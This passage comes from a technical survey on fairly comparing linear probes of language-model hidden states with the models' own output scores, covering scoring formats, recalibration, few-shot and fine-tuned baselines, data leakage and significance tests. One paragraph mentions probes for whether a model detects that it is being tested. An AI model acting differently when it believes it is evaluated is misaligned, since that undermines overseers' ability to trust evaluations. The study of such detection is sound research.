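Balancing removes a constant preference for a position, but it doesn't give the model an ability it lacks or make lettered scoring equivalent to cloze scoring. Abbas and colleagues measured how accuracy changed when they quantized the models, which means storing or computing their numbers at lower precision. The changes under cloze scoring barely correlated with those under lettered scoring. The correlation was 0.10, while measurement noise alone would have limited it to about 0.77. Using every rotation raised the correlation only to 0.13, so position preference doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

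Lettered scoring differs from cloze scoring in two ways, because the prompt lists the alternatives and the host answers with a symbol. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) separates the two with a hybrid format. The prompt lists "(D) common octopus" among the options, but the text "common octopus" is scored rather than "(D)". Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, use a similar hybrid that lists the options without letters. If a host does well on a hybrid but badly with lettered scoring, the letters are the problem. If it does well on a hybrid but badly with cloze scoring, it needed the alternatives in the prompt.

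### Asking for a verdict and counting samples

P(True) turns the question into a judgement about one proposed answer:

P(True)(a) = P("True" | q, a, "Is this answer true or false?")

Researchers often divide the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False", so that the two sum to one. Anthropic introduced the score in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Its models first proposed an answer to an open question and then evaluated it. They did encouragingly well, and did better when the prompt also included other answers they had sampled for the same question. The larger models' calibration on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions depended on the questions being in the right format.

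P(True) compares the probabilities of the same two words for every answer, so the answer's length and wording aren't part of the calculation. But a model may be biased towards "True" or "Yes" whatever the answer. On BoolQ, Abbas and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B said "Yes" to 48% of questions at normal precision and 38% at four bits, although "Yes" was correct for 62%. Its AUROC was 0.77, so the probabilities ranked the questions fairly well even though the model said "Yes" too rarely. Fitting a threshold can correct this bias. When choosing among candidate answers to one question, a constant bias doesn't matter because it affects them all equally.

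Judging answers separately can still be less accurate than choosing among them jointly. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested Jev, a hosted model that chooses between options. When Jev judged each option separately, the one with the highest probability of "yes" was right at most 78.5% of the time, counting every tie for first place as correct. When it made a single joint choice among the same options, it was right 85.4% of the time. The separate judgements were more stable, since adding irrelevant options hardly changed the ratio between the original options' probabilities, but this result from one model shows that a more stable score isn't necessarily more accurate.

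Majority voting uses the host's written answers. The researcher samples m answers, groups those that mean the same, and computes

vote(a) = number of samples that give answer a / m

Grouping solves the problem of competing wordings, since "Bathtub" and "A bathtub" count as the same answer, but it also makes the score depend on the person or program that decides which answers match. A vote also gives only a coarse estimate of the probabilities. Answer A in the worked example has a 2% probability, so it has about an 18% chance of appearing at all in ten samples. If the samples include written reasoning, the host can also do many steps of computation before answering, which a probe on the question's activations cannot.

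All of these rules have few-shot versions. The researcher places k solved examples e₁ to eₖ before the question and conditions on them too, so the cloze score becomes log P(a | e₁ … eₖ, q). The examples make the task and the answer format clearer, but they also introduce distortions. Holtzman and colleagues describe other researchers' correction for two of these, a bias towards the most common label among the examples and a bias towards the label of the last example.

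### Measuring probabilities or asking a question

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares testing a model's knowledge of language by reading probabilities off the text with testing it by asking the model a question. To test whether a model has learned English verb agreement, for example, one can give it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. Alternatively, one can quote the same words in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that handled the question perfectly would give the same probabilities both times.

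Hu and Levy compared direct measurement of probabilities with prompting on six models, three versions of Flan-T5 and three of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The models had to predict a sentence's last word, choose the more plausible of two words (such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), and judge the grammar of paired sentences, shown either separately or together. Hu and Levy wrote three kinds of prompt for each task. Direct measurement was nearly always the most accurate, though the exceptions included some of the GPT-3.5 results on plausible words. Prompting and direct measurement also agreed less as the task and the wording of the prompt moved further from predicting the next word. For every model that performed above chance, asking about both sentences together worked better than asking about each on its own.

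They concluded that a model's failure on a question about language doesn't prove that it lacks the knowledge. They suggested treating its probabilities over sentences as something like its competence, and its responses to prompts as its performance. Probing papers make a similar argument about activations and outputs, but here both measurements come from the outputs. The experiments used no solved examples and no chat models, whose token probabilities OpenAI's interface did not provide.

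Cloze scoring, the more direct measurement, has an unusual advantage in grammar tests because of their design. "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" differ by one common word, so length, rarity and alternative wordings have little effect on the comparison. The candidate answers to a factual question can differ in all of these, so cloze scoring may not be the right way to find out which facts a model has learned. The probability of an answer's words is direct evidence of what the model would write next, but only indirect evidence of which candidate it would classify as correct.

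### Which format suits which task

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared lettered scoring with length-normalised cloze scoring on 22 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. These are average accuracies without solved examples:

| Benchmark | Lettered | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5% | 43.9% |
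| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA | 60.3% | 78.0% |

On the first three, cloze scoring alone would have underestimated these models by 23 to 36 points. On the last two, it is lettered scoring alone that would have underestimated them. HellaSwag and PIQA ask for the best continuation of a text, which is close to what language models train on. Many exam questions include the phrase "Which of the following" and make little sense without the list of options. Solved examples helped most in the format that suited the task less, but even with ten of them a gap often remained.

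The choice of scoring method depends on the model's training as well as the task. For base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) recommends leaving the options out of the prompt and normalising the probabilities. For instruction-tuned models, it recommends including a lettered list of options and not normalising. *Global PIQA* also separates the two groups, using cloze scoring for base models and written answers for instruction-tuned ones.

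The best scoring format may also depend on model size. Qian and colleagues compared scoring set-ups on 26 base models with two billion parameters each and on three larger ones. They looked for scores that rise steadily during training, stand clear of chance, and rank models consistently, rather than for the highest accuracy. For the small models, cloze scoring won 76% of its comparisons with other formats and lettered scoring won 20%. For the larger models, the figures were 61% and 38%, but Qian and colleagues call this shift suggestive because they tested only three. At both sizes, using several prompts was better than relying on one. In one of their examples, two reasonable-looking set-ups ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders.

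### A hidden-state advantage that depended on the host score

The importance of these choices for probing is clearest in two versions of the same paper. Armstrong and colleagues first presented their work as *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026). They computed a direction from the hidden states of 50 questions with known answers:

direction = average over questions of [h(q, correct answer) − mean of h(q, wrong answers)]

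Here h is the activation at the last token of the question and one candidate answer, taken about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers and scaled to length one. To answer a new question, they took the dot product of each candidate's activation with the direction and chose the candidate with the highest result.

The earlier text covers five instruction-tuned models with one to eight billion parameters and uses length-normalised cloze scoring as its baseline. On ARC-Challenge, the direction beat this baseline for all five models, by 9.7 to 32.0 points. The largest gain was for Qwen-2.5-7B, from 48% to 80.0%. On TruthfulQA, the gains ranged from about 38 to 52 points. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that generation "fails to route that internal signal to the output distribution", so the models encoded information that their output did not show.

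Results from Lee and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that cloze scoring may set a low baseline. The ARC-Challenge baselines in the earlier text average about 43%, close to the 41.5% that Lee and colleagues found for cloze scoring and far below their 77.8% average for lettered scoring. For Llama-3.1-8B, the direction reached 59.0%, 13.4 points above cloze scoring, but a model of the same name reached 79.4% with the better of Lee and colleagues' two formats. The prompts differ, and the model versions may too, but these differences are unlikely to account for the 20-point gap. For Llama-3.2-1B, the direction and the better format are nearly tied, at 44.7% and 44.3%.

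HellaSwag provides a check in the other direction because cloze scoring is the host's strong format there. In the earlier text, a direction computed from 50 HellaSwag questions scored 6.4 points higher than cloze scoring for Qwen-2.5-1.5B, but 4.7 points lower for Gemma-2-2B and 16.4 points lower for Llama-3.2-1B. Armstrong and colleagues took this to mean that the models represent the coherence of a text differently from factual correctness. We would also expect these results if much of the gain elsewhere came from a weak baseline.

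The current abstract, from October 2026, has a new title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, and a different conclusion. It reports the 12-model comparison described earlier, in which the direction nearly always beats cloze scoring on three knowledge benchmarks but always loses to the host model's best lettered score. On these benchmarks, the information that cloze scoring missed did reach the output, and the researchers could read it by listing the options in the prompt and comparing the probabilities of the option letters.

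The earlier text claimed that models know things they fail to express, so any ordinary way of getting a model to express them is a fair test of that claim, including the lettered score. Lettered scoring may give the host an advantage, because the host is given all the candidates together while the direction scores each one in isolation. Cloze scoring matches the direction's input more closely. The direction's wins over the cloze score are a useful finding about that score, because they show that, for a single question and answer, 50 labels can extract something about correctness that the average token probability misses.

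TruthfulQA is an exception, since the direction beats the host there for all but one of the models. According to the abstract, a direction computed from the answers alone, without the questions, can account for this advantage. If so, true and false answers on TruthfulQA differ in ways that a classifier can detect without seeing the question, and the result would be more a failure to beat a text-only baseline than a discovery of hidden knowledge. The host's score can also be misleading. Abbas and colleagues note that the released single-answer version of TruthfulQA always lists the correct answer first, so a model that tends to pick option A will get an inflated lettered score unless the researcher shuffles the options.

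### Choosing a host score

The evidence favours computing several host scores, choosing between them on held-out data, reporting them all, and comparing the decoder with the strongest.

For a multiple-choice task, the candidates should include at least the summed, length-normalised and prior-corrected cloze scores, a lettered score balanced over option orders, and P(True). Each is worth trying with more than one prompt, and with a few solved examples as well as none. If the task is to judge single answers without alternatives, lettered scoring drops out and P(True) becomes the natural starting point. A cloze score needs some care when a researcher uses it for AUROC across questions, because an answer can have a low score just because the topic is obscure. If the alternatives are available, one can rescale the scores within each question:

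share(a) = exp(score(a)) / sum of exp(score) over all candidates

Qian and colleagues include this among their metrics. It is a true probability, conditional on the listed options, only for the unnormalised sum.

The researcher must choose the format and normalisation using questions that are not in the test set, for the same reason as when choosing a probe's layer. Otherwise the host will look a little better than it is, and the decoder will look worse by comparison. The researcher should choose separately for each model and task, since neither the best format nor the best normalisation carries over reliably.

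Choosing a format separately for each question is riskier. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to do this, and it raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on WinoGrande, a benchmark with two options per question, by 28.3 points to 81.2%. But they list "the index of the answer" among the classifier's inputs. If this means the correct answer, the classifier can learn which format tends to make the model pick that position. Even two independent random guesses per question would give 75% accuracy if someone who knew the answer chose between them, so a gain of this kind wouldn't show what the model can predict by itself.

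Reporting every score lets readers see how much the conclusion depends on the scoring method. Abbas and colleagues found that four-bit quantization raised the accuracy of SmolLM2-1.7B on HaluEval by 9.8 points under length-normalised cloze scoring and by 0.8 under the plain sum. With lettered scoring, it lowered accuracy by 13.6 points in the released order and by 7.3 averaged over both orders. Someone who reported only the first result would conclude that quantization helped, while someone who reported only the third would conclude that it hurt. The report should also state the numerical format. With one common 8-bit method, changing which questions the models processed together altered 0.8% to 6.4% of the answers, compared with at most 0.6% at 16-bit precision. That is enough to create or erase a gain of a few points, so the decoder and the host score should come from the same model at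 the same precision.

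## Giving the decoder and the model the same advantages

Even a carefully chosen host score can start at a disadvantage, because the probe has trained on the task and the host has not. Suppose a host assigns a P(True) between 0.91 and 0.95 to five true statements and between 0.81 and 0.85 to five false ones. At a threshold of 0.5, all ten count as true and the host's accuracy is 50%. But every true statement has a higher P(True) than every false one, so the host's AUROC is 1.0, and a threshold of 0.88 would give 100% accuracy.

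A probe that labels all ten correctly would seem to beat the host by 50 points, but it would have found no information about their truth that the host's output lacks. The labels only had to show where to put the threshold. If P(True) and P(False) sum to one, P(True) is above 0.88 exactly when

(w_True − w_False) · h > 1.99

since 1.99 is the logarithm of 0.88/0.12. The direction is the one already in the host's output matrix, and the labels have only moved the cutoff from 0 to 1.99.

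A trained probe often has several other advantages, and each has a remedy:

| What the probe gets | How to give the host the same |
|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Recalibrate the host on them, put some in its prompt, or fine-tune it on them |
| A fitted threshold | Fit the host's threshold on the same data, or compare AUROC |
| The label convention | Define the labels in the prompt and show solved examples |
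| A choice of layers and positions | Choose them on validation data, and choose the host's prompt and scoring rule there too |
| Extra text or a later reading position | Score the host after the same text |

The label convention includes anything a person couldn't guess from the question alone, such as the "find a hotel" rule in Choo and colleagues' scheme. Reading position matters because a probe that reads an activation after the host has written its answer also has access to that answer and any reasoning in it. The comparable score for the host is P(True) measured after the same text, rather than the host's confidence before writing.

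### The recalibrated host

The simplest recalibrated host has one learned number, the threshold. Platt scaling has two:

p = σ(α · s + β), where s = log P(True) − log P(False)

Here α scales the host's confidence and β shifts it. If α is positive, the statements stay in the same order, so neither method changes AUROC. These methods may explain a probe's lead in accuracy, but not a lead in AUROC.

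A negative α reverses the order of the scores. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* compares probes with untrained output signals at detecting an error planted earlier in a chain of arithmetic. The probes exceed an AUROC of 0.98, and none of the reported output signals exceeds 0.70. For one model, output entropy scored 0.308 because the model was less uncertain when its context contained an error. Platt scaling would learn a negative α here and turn 0.308 into 0.692. The probe's AUROC would still be much higher, but the output signal would no longer score below chance.

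Logistic regression on the candidates' log-probabilities is more flexible:

p = σ(α₁ · log P(True) + α₂ · log P(False) + β)

Because the two words have separate weights, this version can change the order of the statements. A researcher can also add cloze or lettered scores as inputs. If a probe still does better, no weighted sum of these scores predicts the labels as well as the activations do.

Such a regression should use only the logits for the tokens of the candidate answers, so that it measures what the host predicts. The full set of logits determines the final activation, so a regression on all of them is in effect another probe. *What do your logits know?* asked vision-language models whether an image contained a particular object, then trained linear probes on parts of the output. The logits for "Yes" and "No" mostly carried information that affects the answer, such as how noisy the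 image was. With more logits, the probes could also predict details that the question never mentioned, such as the size and material of a sphere when the question was only whether there was a blue one.

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test of how much recalibration matters. The researchers asked three models whether they could answer a question correctly, then compared the probability of "Yes" with the share of 100 sampled answers that were correct. They measured the average squared difference between the two, called the Brier score, so lower is better. Linear probes beat the raw probabilities in all 21 comparisons, which covered three models on seven datasets. When the researchers recalibrated the probabilities with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the training labels, the probes won only 14. For Qwen3-8B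 on TriviaQA, recalibration cut the model's Brier score from 0.325 to 0.148, compared with 0.116 for the probe, so miscalibration accounted for about 85% of the original gap.

This result is less clear-cut for two reasons. The Brier score rewards predictions close to a model's average accuracy, so part of the improvement required only learning how often the model is right. Also, five of the host's seven wins were for gpt-oss-20b. Unlike the other two models, it generates more than one token to reach its verdict, which gives it an advantage over a probe that reads only the question.

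Improving the answer format doesn't make up for missing labels. In *MedProb* (2026), which covers medical questions about images, scoring the options by likelihood instead of reading free-text answers raised the host models' average accuracy from 59.8% to 64.4%. The probes averaged 78.6%. The paper concludes that the probes' advantage reflects richer access to the model's internal representations, not merely the answer format. But the probes also had training labels that likelihood scoring doesn't use, and these could explain some of the remaining 14-point gap.

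Some corrections need no labels. Contextual calibration gives the model an empty input such as "N/A" and rescales its output probabilities to remove any preference it shows among the answers. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), this raised a 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic from 43.9% to 73.9%. Using labels can improve accuracy further. In one set of results from *Enhancing In-context Learning via Linear Probe Calibration* (2024), average accuracy is 48.1% without correction, 58.3% with contextual calibration and 63.1% with a linear correction of the output probabilities fitted to labels. A label-free rule can also fail to help. When Zhan and colleagues used the average score for each cancer as the threshold for predicting death, accuracy was 74.7%, no better than with a threshold of 0.5. Thresholds fitted to labels raised accuracy to 86.5%, and all of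 them were 0.998 or higher.

### Solved examples from the probe's training set

If the probe still outperforms the model when the model's prompt includes some of the probe's training items, the probe could be using information the model doesn't express, or patterns that take more labeled examples to learn than fit in a prompt.

Few-shot prompts do not always improve a model's predictions, however. Zhan and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B five labelled patients before each new one, drawn from much the same records as the 8,126 used to train their probe. Accuracy rose from 75.1% to nearly 83% because the model predicted death less often. But AUROC fell by 0.034 when the examples were similar patients and by 0.043 when they were random ones. The model's answers moved towards the outcomes in the examples, so it was more likely to predict death after seeing more patients who had died. The probe's AUROC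 was higher than the model's by 0.011 without examples and by 0.045 with similar patients as examples. A researcher who used only the few-shot model as the baseline, assuming it was stronger, would have reported a gain about four times as large.

The choice of examples also matters. With four examples, the model in *Calibrate Before Use* averaged 61.0% on the news task before calibration, with a standard deviation of 10.9 points across sets of examples. A single few-shot prompt is therefore a poor baseline. Averaging over several sets is better, as is using validation data to decide whether to include examples at all.

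### Fine-tuning the host

The baseline most favorable to the model is to fine-tune it on the probe's labels. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) notes that the probes' higher accuracy may be unsurprising, since they learn from many examples while the model answers without any. But on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, its probes were 1.7% more accurate than even a fine-tuned model. Access to labels can't explain that lead, though poor fine-tuning could, for instance with a badly chosen learning rate.

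A tie is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning changes the host's computations, so the fine-tuned model may have learned something that the original could not do. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that accuracy doesn't distinguish between bringing out an ability the model already had and teaching a new one. Both can start from the same score and improve with more data. They propose measuring how much information the model absorbs from the labels:

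excess description length = Σ (loss on each example before training on it) − n × (final loss on new examples)

The sum covers the n training examples on their first pass. Suppose the labels are balanced between true and false and the host begins by guessing, so that each label initially adds one bit. If the host answers almost perfectly after ten examples, the total is about ten bits. If it improves slowly over a thousand examples, the total may be several hundred. A model that needed only to learn the answer format would have a total near the first figure, while one that had to learn the subject would have a total closer to the second. Donoway and colleagues treat learning the format as a brief early phase, distinct from acquiring a capability.

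Fine-tuning can draw on information the model already had or teach it new information, and there is no sharp line between the two. But a researcher can fine-tune on 10, 100 and 1,000 labels and see when the score improves. If most of the improvement requires the full training set, the fine-tuned score no longer measures what the model already had. The same is true if a much weaker model reaches a similar score after the same training.

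### Layers, splits and prompts

Choosing a probe's layer by its test score inflates that score, by an amount that varies a lot between studies. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) studies models of brain recordings rather than language. Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the output when the layer was chosen on test data, but did worse than the output when it was chosen on validation data. In 11, a real advantage remained. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, found a much smaller effect when they probed 16 language models for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter. Picking the best layer on the test data added between 0.001 and 0.019 to accuracy.

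Nested cross-validation avoids the problem when data is scarce. The researcher sets aside test items in an outer split, then chooses the layer using further splits of the remaining items. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) did this 50 times on 444 programming tasks. Layer 30 was chosen in 16 of the runs and layer 29 in 13, so the data didn't identify a single best layer.

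The probe also gains an unfair advantage when related items appear on both sides of the split. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested detectors of false answers to questions about scientists. For Mistral, a small neural network had an AUROC of 0.681 when no scientist appeared in both the training and test sets, and 0.867 when the questions were split at random. Another detector rose only from 0.824 to 0.846, so leakage can change which method looks best. Leakage doesn't always matter, since the probes in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* still detected planted errors when all versions of a problem stayed on the same side of the split. A score taken from the host model without any training gains nothing from leakage, so any inflation of the probe's score adds to its apparent lead.

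Leakage can also lower a score. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) corrects two results from its first version, in which probes predicted people's preferences between paired replies. One dataset included each pair twice, once with the order reversed. The probe was designed to give opposite predictions for opposite inputs, so learning one version also gave it the right answer for the other, and it scored 84.5%. A second probe judged replies one at a time and scored 21.75%, well below chance. For 74% of its test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training data with the opposite label, and the probe tended to copy that label. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports a similar failure, with an accuracy of 0.244 at one layer that rose to 0.56 when both members of each pair were kept on the same side of the train-test split.

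The prompt should be matched as carefully as the split. Zhan and colleagues read the probe's activations and the host's answer from the same prompt. They also scored the host with an earlier study's wording, which didn't explain what the answer words meant. This lowered the host's AUROC by 0.025, more than twice the probe's lead on the shared prompt. Comparing the probe with this lower score would have more than tripled its lead.

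Some prompts work for a probe but not for the host model. Acharya and colleagues could probe activations after an unfinished sentence such as 'The last letter of the word "cat" is', but larger models tended to continue the sentence instead of answering, so they based their claims about the output on prompts with three solved examples. Probes are sensitive to wording too. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studied probes for whether a model detects that it is being tested. Two published studies had disagreed about whether the probe's score rises or falls with model size, and Noël reproduced both results by changing only the prompts. Using the same prompt for the probe and the host removes a bias, but several prompts are needed to show that the probe's gain over the host doesn't depend on the wording.

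### Economic statistics

Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, tested whether language models contain better estimates of economic statistics than they write down. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and compared two estimates. One was the number the model wrote. The other came from ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large weights, on the last token's activation at layer 25 of 32. They measured how well each estimate ranked the counties or firms, using Spearman correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation:

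| Statistic | Written answer | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| County population | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| County unemployment rate | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| County mortgages at least 90 days overdue | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| County businesses per 100,000 people | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Firm's total assets | 0.81 | 0.93 |

These figures come from five-fold cross-validation, in which the linear model trains on about 80% of the labels. But with only 50 labels, it was already better on nearly all variables across five datasets.

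Much of this comparison is fair. Both estimates use the same prompt and test items, and no state appears in both the training and test data. A fitted rescaling wouldn't help the language model, because stretching or shifting its numbers can't change their ranking. Buckmann and colleagues also tried a direct question, five solved examples and a request to think carefully before answering, and found that the unfinished sentence worked best on average. In a separate test, a reasoning model wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer without consistently improving on its base model, although it did much better on the three county statistics where the base model was weakest. The linear model beat both the reasoning model and its base model on most variables.

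In their strongest control, they trained a small neural network on true values of the other statistics but used the host's written answers as labels for the target statistic. On average, its correlations were 7.2 points higher than those of the written answers, so access to the target's true values can't explain the whole effect. Some of this gain may come from averaging out noise in the written answers, which repeated sampling might also achieve.

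The linear model still had other advantages. Buckmann and colleagues chose layer 25 because it did best in their results, but the layers differed little except for the earliest one they examined. Scoring the host on a single written number put it at a greater disadvantage. For most county statistics, these numbers clustered on a few values, while the linear model could give every county a different estimate. Averaging over the numbers to which the host assigns high probability would have given a finer score.

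The linear model may also have learned from the labels what to predict. For US firms, it did about equally well on most variables whether the prompt named the statistic or contained only the firm's name. The activations therefore need only contain general information about a firm, from which the regression learns to estimate its assets or profits. Labels can also be used with a host's written answers. Buckmann and colleagues report that in *What Can LLM Tell Us About Cities?* (2024), Z. Li and colleagues asked a model for the values of related features and trained a predictor on its answers, which did as well as a linear model on the activations. The linear model does do better than a single written answer, but this doesn't show that the language model had worked out a county's mortgage arrears and failed to report them.

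### Comparing numbers

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found a much larger gap. They asked seven models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, to pick the larger of two numbers, one of them in scientific notation (for example, 5.7 × 10² and 580). The models' written answers were 50% to 70% accurate, where chance is 50%. Linear probes on the last token of the prompt were 93.5% to 98.9% accurate.

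Yuchi and colleagues trained the probes on 8,000 labelled pairs, while the model saw one solved example. The probes read prompts without that example, to isolate what the model encodes by itself. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always picked the second number. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the numbers in the solved example, Llama-2 always picked the first, so it was copying the position of the example's answer and ignoring the values.

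A threshold might have corrected some of this. A model that always picks the second number may still give the first number a somewhat higher probability when the first is larger, just as the host with the ten statements gave true ones a higher P(True). Yuchi and colleagues scored only the written answers, so we don't know how well the probabilities ranked the pairs. They also tried up to five examples, alternating the position of the correct answer. This helped every model and removed the position bias in Llama-2, Mistral and OLMo-2, but all seven models stayed near chance when the numbers were very close. They kept one example for their main result because they think such basic questions should need as few as possible.

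They also fine-tuned the models on the probes' training pairs, although their purpose was to improve the answers rather than to provide a baseline:

| Model | One example | Fine-tuned | Probe on original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 86.7% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 84.1% | 97.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 94.4% | 98.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% | 96.4% | 94.8% |
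| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 95.7% | 96.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 87.8% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 96.2% | 98.9% |
| Average | 57.3% | 91.6% | 96.4% |

Fine-tuning cut the probes' average lead from 39 points to about 5, and Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than its probe. But 8,000 examples may be enough to teach a model to compare numbers across notations, so we can't tell from these scores how much the original models could already do. Fine-tuning on much smaller sets would help to separate what the models could already do from what they learned in fine-tuning.

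The same doubt applies to the probes. Yuchi and colleagues show that activations encode the logarithm of each number almost linearly, and comparing two numbers only requires subtracting one logarithm from the other. If both logarithms are available at the last token, a linear probe can learn the subtraction from its labels, even if the model never makes the comparison. For four of the seven models, the probe did much better on close pairs than a comparison of the decoded values. They infer that these models compare the numbers internally. For the other three, the probe, rather than the model, may be making the comparison.

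## How to measure the gain over the model's log-probabilities

Even when the host and the probe have had the same prompts, labels and choice of settings, a researcher still has to decide how to measure the difference between them. The simplest measure is the difference in accuracy on the same test items:

accuracy gain = (items the probe gets right − items the host gets right) / number of items

*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) reports a large gain of this kind. Its probes detect insecure Python code with 72% to 77% accuracy, while the five host models reach 49% to 52% when asked for a yes-or-no answer. With 152 test samples, a gap of 21 to 28 points is too large to be due to chance. But the probes were trained on code from the same dataset, and a host model can score near 50% just because it outputs "yes" too often.

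Smaller gains need a significance test. Suppose a host is right on 700 of 1,000 items and a probe on 740, a gain of 4 points. McNemar's test looks only at the items where one is right and the other wrong. If the host alone is right on b items and the probe alone on c, then

McNemar's statistic = (c − b)² / (b + c)

If the two were equally accurate, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either of them, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The same 4-point gain can give very different results:

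| | More disagreement | Less disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 690 |
| Only the host right | 60 | 10 |
| Only the probe right | 100 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 200 | 250 |
| McNemar's statistic | 10 | 26.7 |
| 95% interval for the gain, in points | 1.5 to 6.5 | 2.5 to 5.5 |

A split of 50 to 10 is much less likely to occur by chance than a split of 100 to 60. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts one from the difference before squaring it, a correction that lowers the statistic to about 25.4 for the first split and 9.5 for the second. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses an exact version of the test, which calculates the probability of the split directly from the binomial distribution and is better when there are few disagreements.

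A study that reports only the two accuracies hides all this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question, because

variance of the gain = [Var(host) + Var(probe) − 2 · Cov(host, probe)] / n

Here Var and Cov are the variance and covariance of the scores on single items. When two predictors tend to score well on the same items, their scores have a positive covariance, which makes the estimate of their difference more precise. Treating 70% and 74% as results from independent samples leaves out the covariance and gives an interval of 0.1 to 7.9 points in both cases.

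McNemar's test shows which predictor is more accurate, but not how accurate the two would be if combined. On true-or-false statements, random guessing would be right on about 150 of the 300 items that the host gets wrong, so the 100 items that only the probe gets right need not reflect knowledge missing from the host's output.

### Repeated answers and shared training data

All these calculations treat the items as independent. If the 1,000 items are ten sampled answers to each of 100 questions, they may be far from independent. In the extreme case, each predictor is either right on all ten answers to a question or wrong on all ten. The column with less disagreement then contains only 100 independent observations, with one question that only the host gets right and five that only the probe gets right. McNemar's statistic drops from 26.7 to 2.7, and the exact test gives a 22% probability of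 a split at least this uneven arising by chance.

Real data usually falls between these extremes. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% on another, RACE-H.

A grouped bootstrap accounts for the similarity among answers to the same question without assuming how similar they are. The researcher draws 100 questions at random from the 100, with replacement, and includes all ten of a question's answers each time it is drawn. They score the host and the probe on this sample, record the difference, and repeat thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences is the 95% confidence interval. Resampling single answers would treat the ten answers to a question as independent evidence even when they are nearly identical.

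Cross-validation creates another kind of dependence, because the training sets of different folds overlap. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, simulated comparisons between models with the same expected performance. With ten folds, standard paired tests found a difference about 19% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. Repeating the cross-validation 30 times, which many researchers do for stability, raised this to 77%. On one dataset, using individual items instead of fold averages raised the false-positive rate from 24% to 38%. McNemar's test also uses individual items, so it is safest on a single fixed test set. Even there, it tests only the probe that the researcher trained, and a probe trained on another sample might do better or worse.

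### Rankings and probabilities

The AUROC gain is the probe's AUROC minus the host model's. AUROC doesn't use a cutoff, so a badly placed one can't create a gain. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it misses any improvement in the predictions that leaves the ranking unchanged.

The log-likelihood gain measures the change in the probability of the correct label:

log-likelihood gain = average over items of [log p_probe(true label) − log p_host(true label)]

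Suppose the host gives the true label a probability of 0.60 and the probe gives it 0.75. The gain on this item is ln(0.75/0.60) = 0.223 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 0.32 bits after dividing by ln 2. Accuracy would show no gain, because both predictors are right. One confident mistake can cancel many such gains. If the probe gives another true label a probability of 0.05 where the host gave it 0.60, it loses 2.48 nats, about eleven times the gain on the first item.

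The log loss is the negative of the average log-likelihood. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that the expected value of both the log loss and the Brier score is lowest when the predicted probability is the true one. A host that exaggerates will therefore score badly even if its ranking is perfect. The host in the last section that gave even false statements a P(True) above 0.8 has an AUROC of 1 but a log loss of 0.92 nats, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by always predicting 50%. A researcher who measures log-likelihood should recalibrate the host first, or much of the gain may come from correcting its confidence.

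### Usable information

Another advantage of log-likelihood is that it connects probing to information theory. Mutual information is the usual measure of how much one variable reveals about another, but it doesn't suit probing because it ignores how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans even though nobody without the key can read them. Similarly, if a language model's activations determine the input text, they have exactly as much mutual information with any label as the text itself.

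V-information, which that paper introduced, counts only what a chosen family of functions V can extract. For a linear probe, V is the set of all linear classifiers. If Y is the label and R is whatever the probe reads, then

H_V(Y | R) = the lowest expected log loss that any function in V can reach when it reads R

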